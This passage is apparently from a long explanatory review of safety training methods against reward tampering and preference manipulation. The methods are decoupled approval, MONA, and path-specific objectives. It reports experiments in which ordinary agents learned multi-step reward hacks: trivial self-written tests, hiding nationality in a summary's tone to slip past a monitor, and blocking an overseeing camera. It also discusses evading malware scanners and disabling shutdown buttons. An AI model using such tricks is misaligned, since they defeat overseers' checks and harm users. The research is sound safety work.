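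Decoupling still helps a little. With coupled approval, the outrage feed would get 10 and the balanced feed 6, so training would favour outrage from any starting point. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval may avoid tampering more generally if self-aggrandizing actions are unlikely enough at each step, but they leave the proof to future work. An app that starts out showing very little outrage might be safe for this reason.

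Starting each round with a new reader is an assumption that favors decoupling. If the same reader came back and stayed hooked, after a single showing she would rate outrage 10 and balance 2 every time. Shah raised a similar concern about the experiments, which put the blocks back in place for every new episode. Decoupling prevents training from reinforcing tampering, but a system that learns by trial and error may have to try it first. This may be acceptable if each attempt does little harm, but decoupling doesn't help if one attempt causes permanent damage. Shah thought that a more advanced system, able to reason about its actions before trying them, might never tamper if it had no incentive to.

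So the proof covers influence that inflates all ratings equally but not influence that changes what the judge likes, which is probably the greater danger for a system that works with people's preferences.

### What the judge has to know

The app's developers could avoid the problem of hooked readers by asking someone else to judge, such as an editor who doesn't read the feeds all day. The editor would need to know what each feed does to readers. With coupled approval, she could look at what happened after the app showed a feed, although this would also give the app a chance to influence her. With decoupled approval, she often has to rate a feed that nobody saw, without any clicks or complaints to look at, so she can mark outrage down for hooking readers only if she predicts that it would hook them. To make that prediction, she needs the human model that the developers wanted to keep away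 from optimization, either in her head or in a tool.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Their theory assumes that the judge knows the world well enough that always choosing the action with the highest approval also gives the best long-run results. This was easy to arrange in REALab, because the judge was a network trained on the true rewards. The network also supplied ratings without human labor, and most of the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps. Human ratings are expensive, though Uesato and colleagues point to earlier approval-based systems that learned the video game Bowling from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

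Larger actions can be easier to judge. A person would struggle to rate a robot's individual motor commands but could say whether it should go to the kitchen. However, larger actions also give a system more room to tamper within a single step, which makes decoupling more important. AI assistance can also help the judge, and Christiano's own programme relied on it, but the assistance then has to be trustworthy too.

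Byrnes is sceptical of that programme but thinks the idea of approval-directed agents may be worth saving. He sees two unsolved problems. An AI system that considers many plans would need a learned substitute for the human judge, and the substitute may come to differ from the person it replaces. The system would also be limited by what the judge understands. If it were inventing a technology and its idea relied on concepts she didn't know, neither she nor an accurate imitation of her could tell whether the idea was worth trying.

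## Myopic approval, or judging each step before its results are known

Most of the improvement that Uesato and colleagues measured in REALab came from training on the judge's rating of the current action alone, rather than from decoupling. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind, with Rohin Shah as senior author, built a training method around this feature and called it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. The system takes an action, and a judge rates that same action by how useful she expects it to be, without waiting to see the results. Training credits the action with this rating and any immediate reward, but not with anything that happens later.

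*MONA*, the paper that describes the method, distinguishes single-step from multi-step reward hacking. A chatbot that flatters a user to get a good rating is hacking in a single step, because one undesired reply is enough to earn the reward. A multi-step hack is an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to succeed. The planner in the two-day news app uses a multi-step hack, because showing outrage on only one of the days would earn fewer clicks than never showing it.

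Multi-step hacks tend to be harder to catch because early steps can undermine the checks on later ones, and a long sequence of actions can lead to situations that no person has seen before. MONA defends only against multi-step hacks.

### What each kind of training rewards

Let r(s, a) be the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and let the agent be at step i of a task. The table shows what the agent tries to maximize when it chooses action aᵢ.

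| Training | Objective |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …] |
| Purely myopic | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) |
| MONA | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ) |

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Setting it to 0 turns the ordinary objective into the myopic one. A is the approval term, the judge's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

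Ordinary training and MONA both produce agents that can act with the future in mind. An ordinary agent learns from later rewards which of its earlier actions worked out well, while a MONA agent learns which actions a judge expects to work out well. The judge could be a person, a written rule or another AI system. Judging can take as long as necessary, and could even include a research project on a single action, but it must not use the action's actual result.

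To train an agent this way, developers record whole attempts at a task as usual. They then split each attempt into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run a standard training algorithm on the separate steps.

The agent's capability depends on the quality of the approval. Suppose A is the total reward that an expert would collect if she took over right after the action. The agent could always choose the action that the expert would have chosen, so the action with the highest A is at least as good as hers by this measure. *MONA* proves that a perfectly trained agent of this kind earns at least as much over the whole task as the expert does, so MONA can improve on imitating her. If the expert's strategy is the best possible one, the agent's is too. But if the reward is clicks and the expert is the planner that hooks readers, the agent will learn to hook them as well.

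In the news app, a myopic agent with no approval term shows the balanced feed on day 1 because it expects 6 clicks from it that day and 5 from the alternative. The reader stays mixed, so the agent makes the same choice on day 2.

However, this relies on outrage being less popular at first. If a mixed reader gave the outrage feed 7 clicks, the myopic agent would show it on day 1 and hook her without any planning. An editor could prevent this by setting the approval for outrage more than 1 point below the approval for balance, but the editor would have to know that outrage hooks people.

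### The incentives that remain

Theorem 3.1 of *MONA* applies the path test for control incentives to each action separately. In ordinary training, paths lead from the action through later states to later rewards, which count towards the action's score. In MONA, later rewards don't count towards the score, and no arrow leads from them or from later states to anything that does, so there is no control incentive over those rewards or states. The only remaining paths go through the next state to the immediate reward and the approval.

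A MONA agent can therefore still be rewarded for making a bad plan sound sensible. The DeepMind team say that MONA cannot stop a chatbot from flattering users in individual replies. MONA would not have corrected the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used for GPT-4o. It would remove the reward for winning a user over in one conversation so that she rates the next few more generously, provided each reply counts as a separate step.

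The theorem is also about incentives, not behaviour. An agent might begin a multi-step hack by luck, because the first step looked good to the judge, and then exploit it. Habits from earlier training might also lead it to plan ahead in ways nobody rewarded. The DeepMind team could not rule this out mathematically, but they consider finding a hack by accident much less dangerous than searching for one.

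### Three experiments

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Within each task, both methods received the same feedback, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps. Two of the tasks had just two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller language models at the time.

One of these was a programming task in which the model read a problem in plain English, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The solution's reward was mainly the share of these tests it passed, so the model could score well by writing tests that were correct but trivial.

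After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agent responded to a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary agents scored higher on their own tests, while MONA agents scored higher on a separate set of good tests. Both kinds of agent tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

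The set-up was somewhat artificial. The researchers had to tell Gemini to act as a bad programmer, because it was already so good at these problems that training would have had nothing to improve. They also deducted points for long programs, which probably favored the trivial solutions.

The loan task tested whether an agent would learn to pass itself hidden information. The model summarized an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitoring model deducted points if the summary mentioned or hinted at nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The applicant's cash flow, meaning whether income exceeded expenses, gave the right answer only 70 percent of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without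 using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The ordinary agent scored well above this, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that her margin was extremely low and needed careful thought. Changing nationality across the whole dataset greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score, which confirms that nationality was driving its decisions. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the change.

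The monitor seems to have mattered less than one might expect. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality only through tone. The model probably tended not to mention nationality even before training. The loan task is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to send itself hidden messages, but weaker evidence that the monitor's penalties caused the hiding.

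The remaining task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small simulated grid, where an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want it to push in only one. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can use one box to block the camera's view and then push both in. The researchers calculated the approval term from how well a properly behaved agent could do from each position, and could add random errors to simulate a less reliable judge. They could also vary the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the agent optimized.

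With MONA, which uses a horizon of one step, the agent did not learn to block the camera. Agents blocked it more often as the horizon grew longer. But when the approval was very noisy, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. The researchers also applied MONA to an agent that already blocked the camera every time. It learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch, so MONA can correct an agent that has already learned the hack, as well as keep agents from discovering it.

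Another experiment was inconclusive. The team expected two language-model agents bidding in a series of auctions to learn, under ordinary training, to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes signalling to each other through the size of their bids, but settled on competing normally, as they did under MONA. The team suspects problems with the training set-up. Whatever the cause, ordinary training does not reliably find every profitable multi-step strategy.

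### When the approval depends on results

MONA loses much of its benefit if the judge looks at the results of a step. The researchers showed this in the loan task by passing each summary to a frozen model, one that training no longer changed, and letting it decide whether to grant the loan. They used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary.

The agent now had nothing to gain by leaving messages for itself. But it learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model accepted Welsh applicants and rejected English ones. When the researchers changed the applicants' nationality, the model's decisions changed accordingly.

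The summary didn't mention nationality, but its tone still moved the frozen model towards the decision that earned the writer points, much as it would have moved a human reader. Myopia had removed the agent's incentive to coordinate with its future self, but the new approval had created an incentive to steer someone else.

The outcome in the news app also depends on where the approval comes from. Suppose the approval for the day 1 feed is the number of clicks on day 2, predicted or observed. The table gives the total credit for each day 1 choice.

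| Source of the approval | Balanced on day 1 | Outrage on day 1 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | Balanced |
| An editor predicts the clicks if she shows the balanced feed on day 2 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Balanced |
| A forecaster predicts the clicks if the app shows the most-clicked feed on day 2 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 5 + 10 = 15 | Outrage |
| A frozen copy of the click-maximizing app runs day 2 and counts the clicks | 6 + 6 = 12 | 5 + 10 = 15 | Outrage |

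The forecaster never looks at a result, but her approval has the same effect as the frozen app's because she predicts the clicks correctly and doesn't ask whether they are good for the reader. *MONA* warns of a similar problem with using prediction markets as judges. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and so raise the approval, without anyone pointing out that the designers would object.

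An editor who imagines finishing the job herself is a safer but restrictive judge, because she approves only of actions that would help her own plan. The DeepMind team thinks the best judge will often be one who assumes the agent will continue the task, does not see what it does next, and approves of an action only if she can see why it would help.

### Approval from a learned judge

People can't rate every step of a long training run, so a trained model would probably have to supply most of the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is a first attempt to test this.

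Heath began with DeepMind's released data, in which the ordinary agent hacked its reward in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. Heath then replaced DeepMind's calculated approval with two simple statistical models trained on records of the task. One predicted the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

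The best agent trained on this learned approval also never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of cases. The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that seldom pushes even one box into the hole is unlikely to complete the longer trick with the camera. This run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's experiments, and Heath ran most versions only once. Longer training might have produced a capable agent or brought the hacking back.

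### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, a co-author of the paper on decoupled approval, argued in 2020 that myopic training gives up a great deal for benefits that nobody had clearly shown. Part of his case was mathematical. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, an ordinary agent will choose the same actions as the myopic one if its reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

which is the approval for the action minus the discounted value of the best approval available in the next state, s′. The news app shows how this works. Let the approval be each day's clicks and let γ be 1. On day 1 the balanced feed earns 6 − 6 = 0 and the outrage feed earns 5 − 10 = −5. Nothing follows day 2, so rewards on that day are just the clicks. A planner that looks two days ahead now expects 0 + 6 = 6 from starting with balance and −5 + 10 = 5 from starting with outrage. These are exactly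 the numbers that the myopic agent compares.

The equivalence also holds in reverse. If the judge's approval is an accurate estimate of the total reward an action will lead to, a myopic agent does best by working out the action's long-run effects, as an ordinary agent would. So Ngo concluded that training an agent myopically doesn't make it think myopically.

Shah agreed, but favoured myopic training for a different reason. A small mistake in a reward for long-run results can make a disastrous strategy score highest. He thought small mistakes in a person's approval of individual actions were unlikely to do this. One of his examples was a program that learned to drive a boat in circles in a racing game because doing so earned points. A person rating its moves one by one would not have approved of the circling.

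Ngo doubted that this advantage would survive in more capable systems. To train an agent to do difficult things, the judge has to predict the results of its actions and rate them. She will then tend to approve of gaining money or influence when they would help, and the agent will learn to seek them. Shah expected the judge to stop approving once she saw the agent trying to take over. Ngo replied that someone who noticed a takeover attempt could equally well add a penalty for it to an ordinary reward.

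Ngo also argued that myopic training would not stop an AI system from manipulating the judge. He imagined a system that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To rate the opening paragraph, the judge has to predict how the book will continue. If she predicts it in detail, she in effect reads the propaganda, which may persuade her to rate the opening more highly. If she can't predict it in that much detail, the system can't manipulate her this way, but she also can't reward plans whose details matter. Someone training a system to build a rocket, for instance, would need to know months ahead which nuts and bolts the rocket will require.

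Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, answered that this doesn't apply to a system trained to imitate its overseer. This training scores the system's output by how closely it matches what the overseer would have done, and nobody has to predict where that output will lead. Ngo accepted the point but did not expect imitation to compete with other kinds of training.

DeepMind's experiments later settled part of this dispute. In 2020 Shah had suggested that a judge could watch a whole attempt at a task and then rate each action separately. Ngo replied that if the attempt ended by fooling the judge, she would approve of every step that led there. The loan experiment with the frozen model supports Ngo's objection, and MONA, which Shah helped develop, does not let the judge see the outcome. But the three main experiments also show a safety benefit that Ngo had doubted, because the same feedback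 produced hacking under ordinary training and none under MONA. His worry about judges who must imagine an agent's plans in detail remains largely untested, since tasks with two steps require little imagination.

### Strategies the judge cannot foresee

In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A judge would probably have rated the move poorly, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. Ngo made the same complaint about more everyday tasks, such as writing a speech. A myopic agent can't learn from how the audience received the speech, as an ordinary agent can, because its judge sees only the draft.

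Shah answered that someone has to predict long-run effects anyway, because developers can't wait decades to find out whether an action was good. He would rather a person make that prediction, perhaps with an AI system's help, than an agent whose aims nobody can yet trust.

How much the loss in performance matters depends on the reward. In Go the reward is perfect, because winning is exactly what the designers want, so restricting the agent to moves that people understand would only make it play worse. MONA makes more sense where a high score may not mean a good result. In 2025 the DeepMind team did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because developers could still catch most reward hacking by monitoring and correct it.

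They expected monitoring to become less reliable as systems improved, particularly if developers also used it in training. Suppose an agent told to make money starts sending out ransomware, and a scanner detects the malicious code. If training penalizes the agent for each detection, an ordinary agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, even if the judge had never thought of the trick, because compressing the code doesn't make the action look more useful to her.

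### How long a step can be

MONA does not prevent hacking within a step, so its protection depends heavily on how much the agent does before the judge rates it. In the programming task, an agent could, in a single step, write a solution that listed the right answer to each test. MONA gave no protection against this, though the penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do it. *MONA* recommends using the largest step that the judge can evaluate accurately, as long as the agent cannot do unacceptable harm within it.

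Such a step may be hard to find for agents that work for hours. If the judge sees only the finished work, the whole job is a single step, and the agent could mislead her with anything it did along the way, much as an ordinary agent could. But judging every action of an agent that acts every thirty seconds for four hours would mean predicting the value of 480 actions. That would be slow and often pointless, since few single clicks or commands have a clear value.

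Shah has suggested something in between for agents that operate a computer. Each step might contain about 100 basic actions, and the judge could see the step's immediate result as well as the actions themselves. He doesn't expect occasional mistakes by the judge to matter much. If the agent should be booking a restaurant table and she wrongly approves of opening the menu, she can approve of going back at the next step. This argument is weaker for actions that can't be undone.

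Developers can also lengthen the horizon instead of the step. The agent then gets credit for the rewards of the next few steps, and the judge's approval covers everything after that. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons tended to improve performance but also led to more hacking. When the researchers changed the task so that blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps, agents could have longer horizons without learning to block it. A developer could use this to choose a horizon if she knew how many steps the shortest dangerous hack would take. In most real tasks she would have to guess that number, and the DeepMind team advises guessing low.

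### Use in practice

Developers mostly train agents on results. *PAIR* (2026) explains that on tasks with many steps, Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm, rewards only a correct final answer. This is close to the opposite of MONA, and it has practical drawbacks too. As the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out, if an agent makes one mistake at its third turn and then does dozens of things right, the mistake and the correct actions all receive the same penalty.

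Researchers therefore have good reasons, apart from safety, to want feedback on individual steps. But such feedback need not be myopic or independent of results. *PAIR* proposes rewarding each step based on signals inside the model that indicate whether it is on course for a correct answer. The forecaster in the news app was similar, and its predictions of success rewarded the hack along with everything else that worked. Ordinary agents in the programming and loan experiments also received feedback on each step, but they still learned multi-step hacks because training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

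*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists MONA among the defences available for AI agents, and Google DeepMind (2025) presented it as a way to keep the long-term plans of AI systems understandable to people. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe MONA as an alternative to the company's usual strategy of strengthening the judge, for which they mostly study debate between AI systems. They mention several safety measures that Google has put into its products or internal systems, but not MONA. The main evidence that MONA works in language models is still the pair of two-step tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

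## Objectives that ignore effects passing through people's preferences

MONA withholds credit even for later results that the designers want. A news app that corrects its mistakes promptly may gain readers over several months, but a myopic agent gets no credit for this gain unless a judge foresees it. Under a *path-specific objective*, the agent plans ahead and gets credit for most later results, but not for those it causes by changing a chosen part of the world, such as what the reader wants. Farquhar and colleagues proposed such objectives in 2022 and argued that several earlier safety designs are special cases of them.

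### Delicate state and stability

Farquhar and colleagues call the protected part of the world the *delicate state*. A state is delicate if it is both *subtle*, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are a likely example.

A state can be subtle for several reasons. Designers may have no defensible ranking of political views, or may have one that they can't put into a formula. They may also be unable to enforce a reward. If the state is the program that computes the agent's reward, the agent can rewrite it to remove the penalty for tampering. Sometimes the law forbids the reward, as it might if developers rewarded a trading system for moving a market price. Sometimes designers want a division of labor, much as we ask judges to apply the law and leave its political consequences to others.

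Removing the credit for effects that pass through a delicate state makes an agent safe only if that state is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence does little harm to it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places, but which someone could fumble with at random, or even use as a mallet, without opening. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people meet influences pushing in many directions and can think critically about them. But stability is hard to prove, because no number of harmless examples rules out a harmful one that would refute it.

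### How the objective works

*Incentives from a causal perspective* analyses control incentives by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other affects it in every other way.

A path-specific objective feeds the two copies different actions. The agent's real choice goes into one copy, and a fixed default goes into the copy that acts through the delicate state. For each decision, the agent does the following:

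1. Take a default action ā, together with a rule for what happens afterwards.
2. Estimate Z(ā), the course that the delicate state would follow under that default.
3. For each available action a, predict the total score U if the agent did a but the delicate state followed Z(ā) anyway.
4. Choose the action with the highest predicted score.

An ordinary agent maximizes E[U(a, Z(a))], where the delicate state Z depends on the agent's action a. The path-specific agent maximizes E[U(a, Z(ā))] instead. Its choice of a can't change Z(ā), so it can't raise its score by influencing the delicate state, and the control incentive disappears. This works only if the estimate of Z(ā) doesn't depend, even indirectly, on the agent's real action.

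In the two-day news app, the simplest default is that the reader stays mixed. The scores are then the same as with the frozen preference model, 12 for two days of balance and 10 for two days of outrage, so the planner chooses balance.

The agent still responds to changes that it did not cause. Suppose a rival app hooked the reader on outrage last week. She now gives the balanced feed 2 clicks a day and the outrage feed 10, so two days of balance score 4 and two days of outrage score 20. The agent uses its human model to infer what she wants, and serves her the outrage feed. But the objective gives it no incentive to change people, including to undo damage that others have done, so it has no reason to try a week of balanced news even if that would unhook her.

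### Choosing a default

Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to estimate how the delicate state would have developed:

- A *policy baseline* simulates what would happen if a trusted policy ran the system instead. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system, people included.
- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how the state usually develops, such as how readers' tastes tend to change over a year. Developers need to know that pattern but don't need to simulate the system.
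- A *fixed state* assumes that nothing changes from the moment of decision. This needs only a record of the current state, and works best when the state would have changed little anyway.

The choice can matter a lot. Suppose the app commits to both days' feeds in advance. The table shows how it would score each plan under different assumptions about a reader who starts out mixed.

| Assumption about the reader on day 2 | Balance twice | Balance, then outrage | Outrage, then balance | Outrage twice |
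|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still mixed (fixed state) | 12 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Hooked with probability ½ (policy baseline that picks feeds at random) | 10 | 13.5 | 9 | 12.5 |
| Hooked whatever the app does (state baseline during a bitter election) | 8 | 16 | 7 | 15 |

On day 1, balance gets one more click than outrage in every row, because the choice no longer affects the reader's assumed state on day 2. So the app never shows outrage in order to hook her. But with the random baseline, it shows outrage on day 2 to a reader who is still mixed, and gets 5 clicks from her instead of 6. A poor default doesn't bring back the control incentive, but it does make the agent plan for a state the reader isn't in. Checking her state again before choosing the second feed would avoid this mistake.

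*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalized an early version of the idea, which came from Chris Olah. In this version, the default is the agent's usual behavior. In the paper's example, a system makes paperclips and is supposed to ignore its influence on whether someone presses its shutdown button. The score is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and rewards shutting down if somebody does. The system can make ten paperclips, which leads someone to press the button, or it can destroy the button first and have time to make only nine.

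As intended, the system has no reason to destroy the button. But no single action is optimal. If it makes ten paperclips, someone presses the button, in which case it would have scored more by shutting down immediately. If it shuts down immediately, nobody presses the button, and it would have scored more by making paperclips. The only consistent solution is to choose between these two actions at random, with equal probability.

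Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend a default that doesn't depend on the agent's current policy. The usual proofs that training converges also require this. They classify decoupled approval as a policy baseline whose default is a second sample from the current policy. With that default, the news app had already changed the readers who served as the baseline, which helps explain why decoupled approval favored outrage once the app showed outrage more than one time in nine.

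### Why experiments can't usually measure it

Suppose the app shows a reader an angry story, and she shares it with friends. Their replies bring her back to the app the next day, an effect the developers are willing to count. The replies also strengthen her taste for angry stories, which the developers want to leave out. No experiment can measure the first effect alone, because it would need a reader whose visits respond as if her friends had replied while her tastes respond as if they had not.

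The problem arises whenever the action affects something that influences the score both through the delicate state and by another route. This is normal over more than one step. Programmers can avoid it in a simulation by feeding one value into the equation for visits and another into the equation for tastes. Outside a simulation, developers need extra assumptions about how people work.

Simulated users are getting better. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model that uses a person's history to predict how they will respond to an item. The researchers took users with strong preferences for a category and changed their five-star ratings in that category to one star, and the model's predictions changed to match. They also used the model in place of users for ten rounds of recommendations. They consider it a useful proxy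 for training, but not an oracle.

But the rating test mainly tests inference. Someone who gave a category one star probably has different tastes from someone who gave it five. A policy baseline requires predicting how the same person's tastes would develop if she saw different things. The edited histories don't show whether the model can do that. A model that could do it well would also be very useful for steering her.

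### Frozen preference models

*Agent Incentives* proposes a frozen preference model, which is the fixed-state version of a path-specific objective. This version is probably the easiest to build, but freezing the model doesn't help if it already reflects the influence it was supposed to exclude.

Suppose an earlier version of the app showed half its readers balance and the other half outrage, on both days. The balanced feed averaged 6 clicks a day. The outrage feed averaged 7.5, with 5 on day 1 and 10 on day 2. If developers train a model on these averages and freeze it, the model will score two days of outrage at 15 and two days of balance at 12. The planner will again choose outrage and hook the reader, even though her actual state on day 2 has no effect on its score.

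*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identified this problem. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently, and uses the same idea to test whether influence is goal-directed. By this test, the influence of the app with the badly trained model is goal-directed. If outrage did not hook people, the old records would show 5 clicks a day for it, and the planner would choose balance. The app's behavior therefore depends, through the training data, on how outrage changes readers. The causal diagram in *Agent Incentives* is the same whether or not the model learned from influenced users, so Kenton and colleagues doubt that such diagrams are a reliable guide to incentives unless they also show where each part of the system came from.

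*Agent Incentives* warns that the model must predict the original user's clicks, and suggests training it on posts offered one at a time. Carey and colleagues suggested showing each user in the training data only one post. In the app, this would mean using only first-day clicks, which correctly gives 6 for balance and 5 for outrage. Koen Holtman, commenting on *Counterfactual control incentives*, pointed out that this gives developers far less data and could make recommendations much worse. It is also hard to apply to existing users, because their first day on the app has passed and can no longer be recorded.

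Developers also have to decide what to freeze. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos a day for each user. Whether a user watches to the end depends equally on how well the video matches their preferences and how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, match their weaknesses. Users' preferences and weaknesses are fixed, so the recommender cannot shift anyone's preferences.

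A recommender with access to both users' preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77 percent of videos. One that chose the video each user would like best got them to finish about 46 percent. Gorman and Armstrong also scored the value to the user, where zero means the user would have done equally well doing something else. The first recommender averaged about −2.4 and the second about +3. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, including the equal weight given to tricks, but they show how a frozen model of clicks could leave people worse off without changing what they want. A frozen model of what people value would be safer, but developers can't infer it directly from clicks.

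### Learning from people without influencing the lesson

Using a fixed state also stops the agent from learning, though an assistant ought to notice when its user changes her mind. But an agent that learns its reward from people while pursuing that reward can gain by influencing what it learns. If the news app asked the reader every evening which feed she valued and used her answer as its goal, it could do better on that goal by getting her to value whatever was easiest to supply.

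*Counterfactual reward* addresses this with a policy baseline. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version by Everitt and others that evaluates the agent by the reward function that would have existed under a default policy. The app would use the answer the reader would have given after an evening with the default feed. That answer reflects any loss of interest in politics that would have happened anyway, but not a loss caused by what the app showed her.

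Armstrong and others reached a similar design by requiring that reward learning be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the agent's actions cannot affect the process by which it learns its reward. In their proposal, the agent can still learn its reward, but the reward depends on what would have happened if the agent had not acted.

Both proposals come from work on agents that tamper with their reward. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this work assumes the delicate state has no direct influence on the rest of the world. That may be reasonable for a file that stores a reward function, but it is a poor assumption for people, because what they want affects what they buy, whom they talk to and how they vote.

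### Two experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first tested path-specific objectives in a very small world. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, it arrives late and earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no reward itself but clears the path.

The person's position is the delicate state, and the objective is calculated as if that position stays fixed. Under this objective, barging gains nothing because the short path would still be blocked, so the agent takes the long one. The last column of the table subtracts 11 for each time the agent barges, to represent what the designers really care about. No agent was trained with this penalty.

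| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | After the penalty for barging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path, but takes the short one if it has barged by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the last agent's behavior reasonable in many cases, because once the person is in the river, taking the long path helps nobody. This reasoning is less reassuring when the delicate state is a preference. An app that accidentally got a reader hooked on outrage would keep serving it to her, and an app that experiments on thousands of readers will have many such accidents.

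Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty for barging would also have solved this problem. They meant the example to show how the objective works, and designed the objective for cases where nobody can write such a penalty.

The other experiment used a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who clicked on a recommendation became more loyal and visited more often, and users became more interested in the topics they saw. Neural networks learned to predict what users would click on. Every 10 steps, copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful ones.

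This selection created the incentive to change users, because a network whose users had become more predictable got more clicks and so more copies. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score used for selection, which now counted the clicks each network would have got if preferences had followed the baseline. They treated preferences as delicate but still let networks gain by increasing users' loyalty, on the view that a service may earn loyalty by being good. A company could in principle make a similar correction when it compares versions of a chatbot by how often users return, though it would have to estimate how each version had changed its users.

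Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slowing it slightly more than the others. The correction left accuracy and the rate of change in loyalty about the same, and it lengthened training by less than 15 percent. An alternative that swaps networks between groups of users seemed to work better at first but led to more drift in the end.

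None of the methods stopped the drift. Preferences shifted even when a policy chose articles at random, because the simulated users always grew fonder of what they saw. An accurate recommender increased the drift because it showed them their favorite topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues could measure how far preferences moved but not how much harm this did, because they had no account of how users' preferences ought to develop.

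### Influence that nobody rewarded

The simulation shows that a system can change people systematically even when it gets no credit for doing so. Good recommendations and preference drift had the same cause, so rewarding the recommendations also produced the drift. In the real world, a narrowing interest in gardening would probably do little damage, but the same process could narrow someone's politics.

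If a mixed reader gave the outrage feed 7 clicks a day, a path-specific news app would hook that reader, as a myopic agent would. Its objective treats the reader's state as fixed, so it would score two days of outrage at 14 and two days of balance at 12. Holtman adds that an agent can choose only among the posts it has. If all of them change people's opinions, opinions will change under any objective.

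In a more worrying example from Armstrong and Gorman, a game company keeps promoting an expensive mace because its data can't separate a player's skill with the mace from an inflated opinion of it. The influence there looks deliberate. The same could happen in the news app if outrage also got readers into the habit of checking the app at midnight, and the developers protected readers' tastes but not their habits. A model that attributed the extra clicks to the habit would still predict 15 clicks from two days of outrage.

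Armstrong argued in the discussion of *Counterfactual control incentives* that this is more dangerous than influence as a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Carey and colleagues had warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy.

More varied data may not solve the problem. Armstrong and Gorman imagine that one of the few players who learn to use a mace without overrating it is an artist who ignores which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then plan for every player based on how the artist behaves.

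### Which changes should earn no credit

Path-specific objectives withhold credit for welcome changes in people's preferences as well as harmful ones. In Holtman's example, an app shows a user five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Each cat post has a 50 percent chance of a click. A first panda post has only a 40 percent chance, but anyone who clicks it grows fond of pandas and clicks all the rest. Five panda posts would average 2 clicks, and five cat posts slightly less than 1. An agent that ignores the change in taste estimates only about 0.7 clicks for the pandas, so it shows cats and gets about half the clicks it could have, even though few people would mind becoming fond of pandas.

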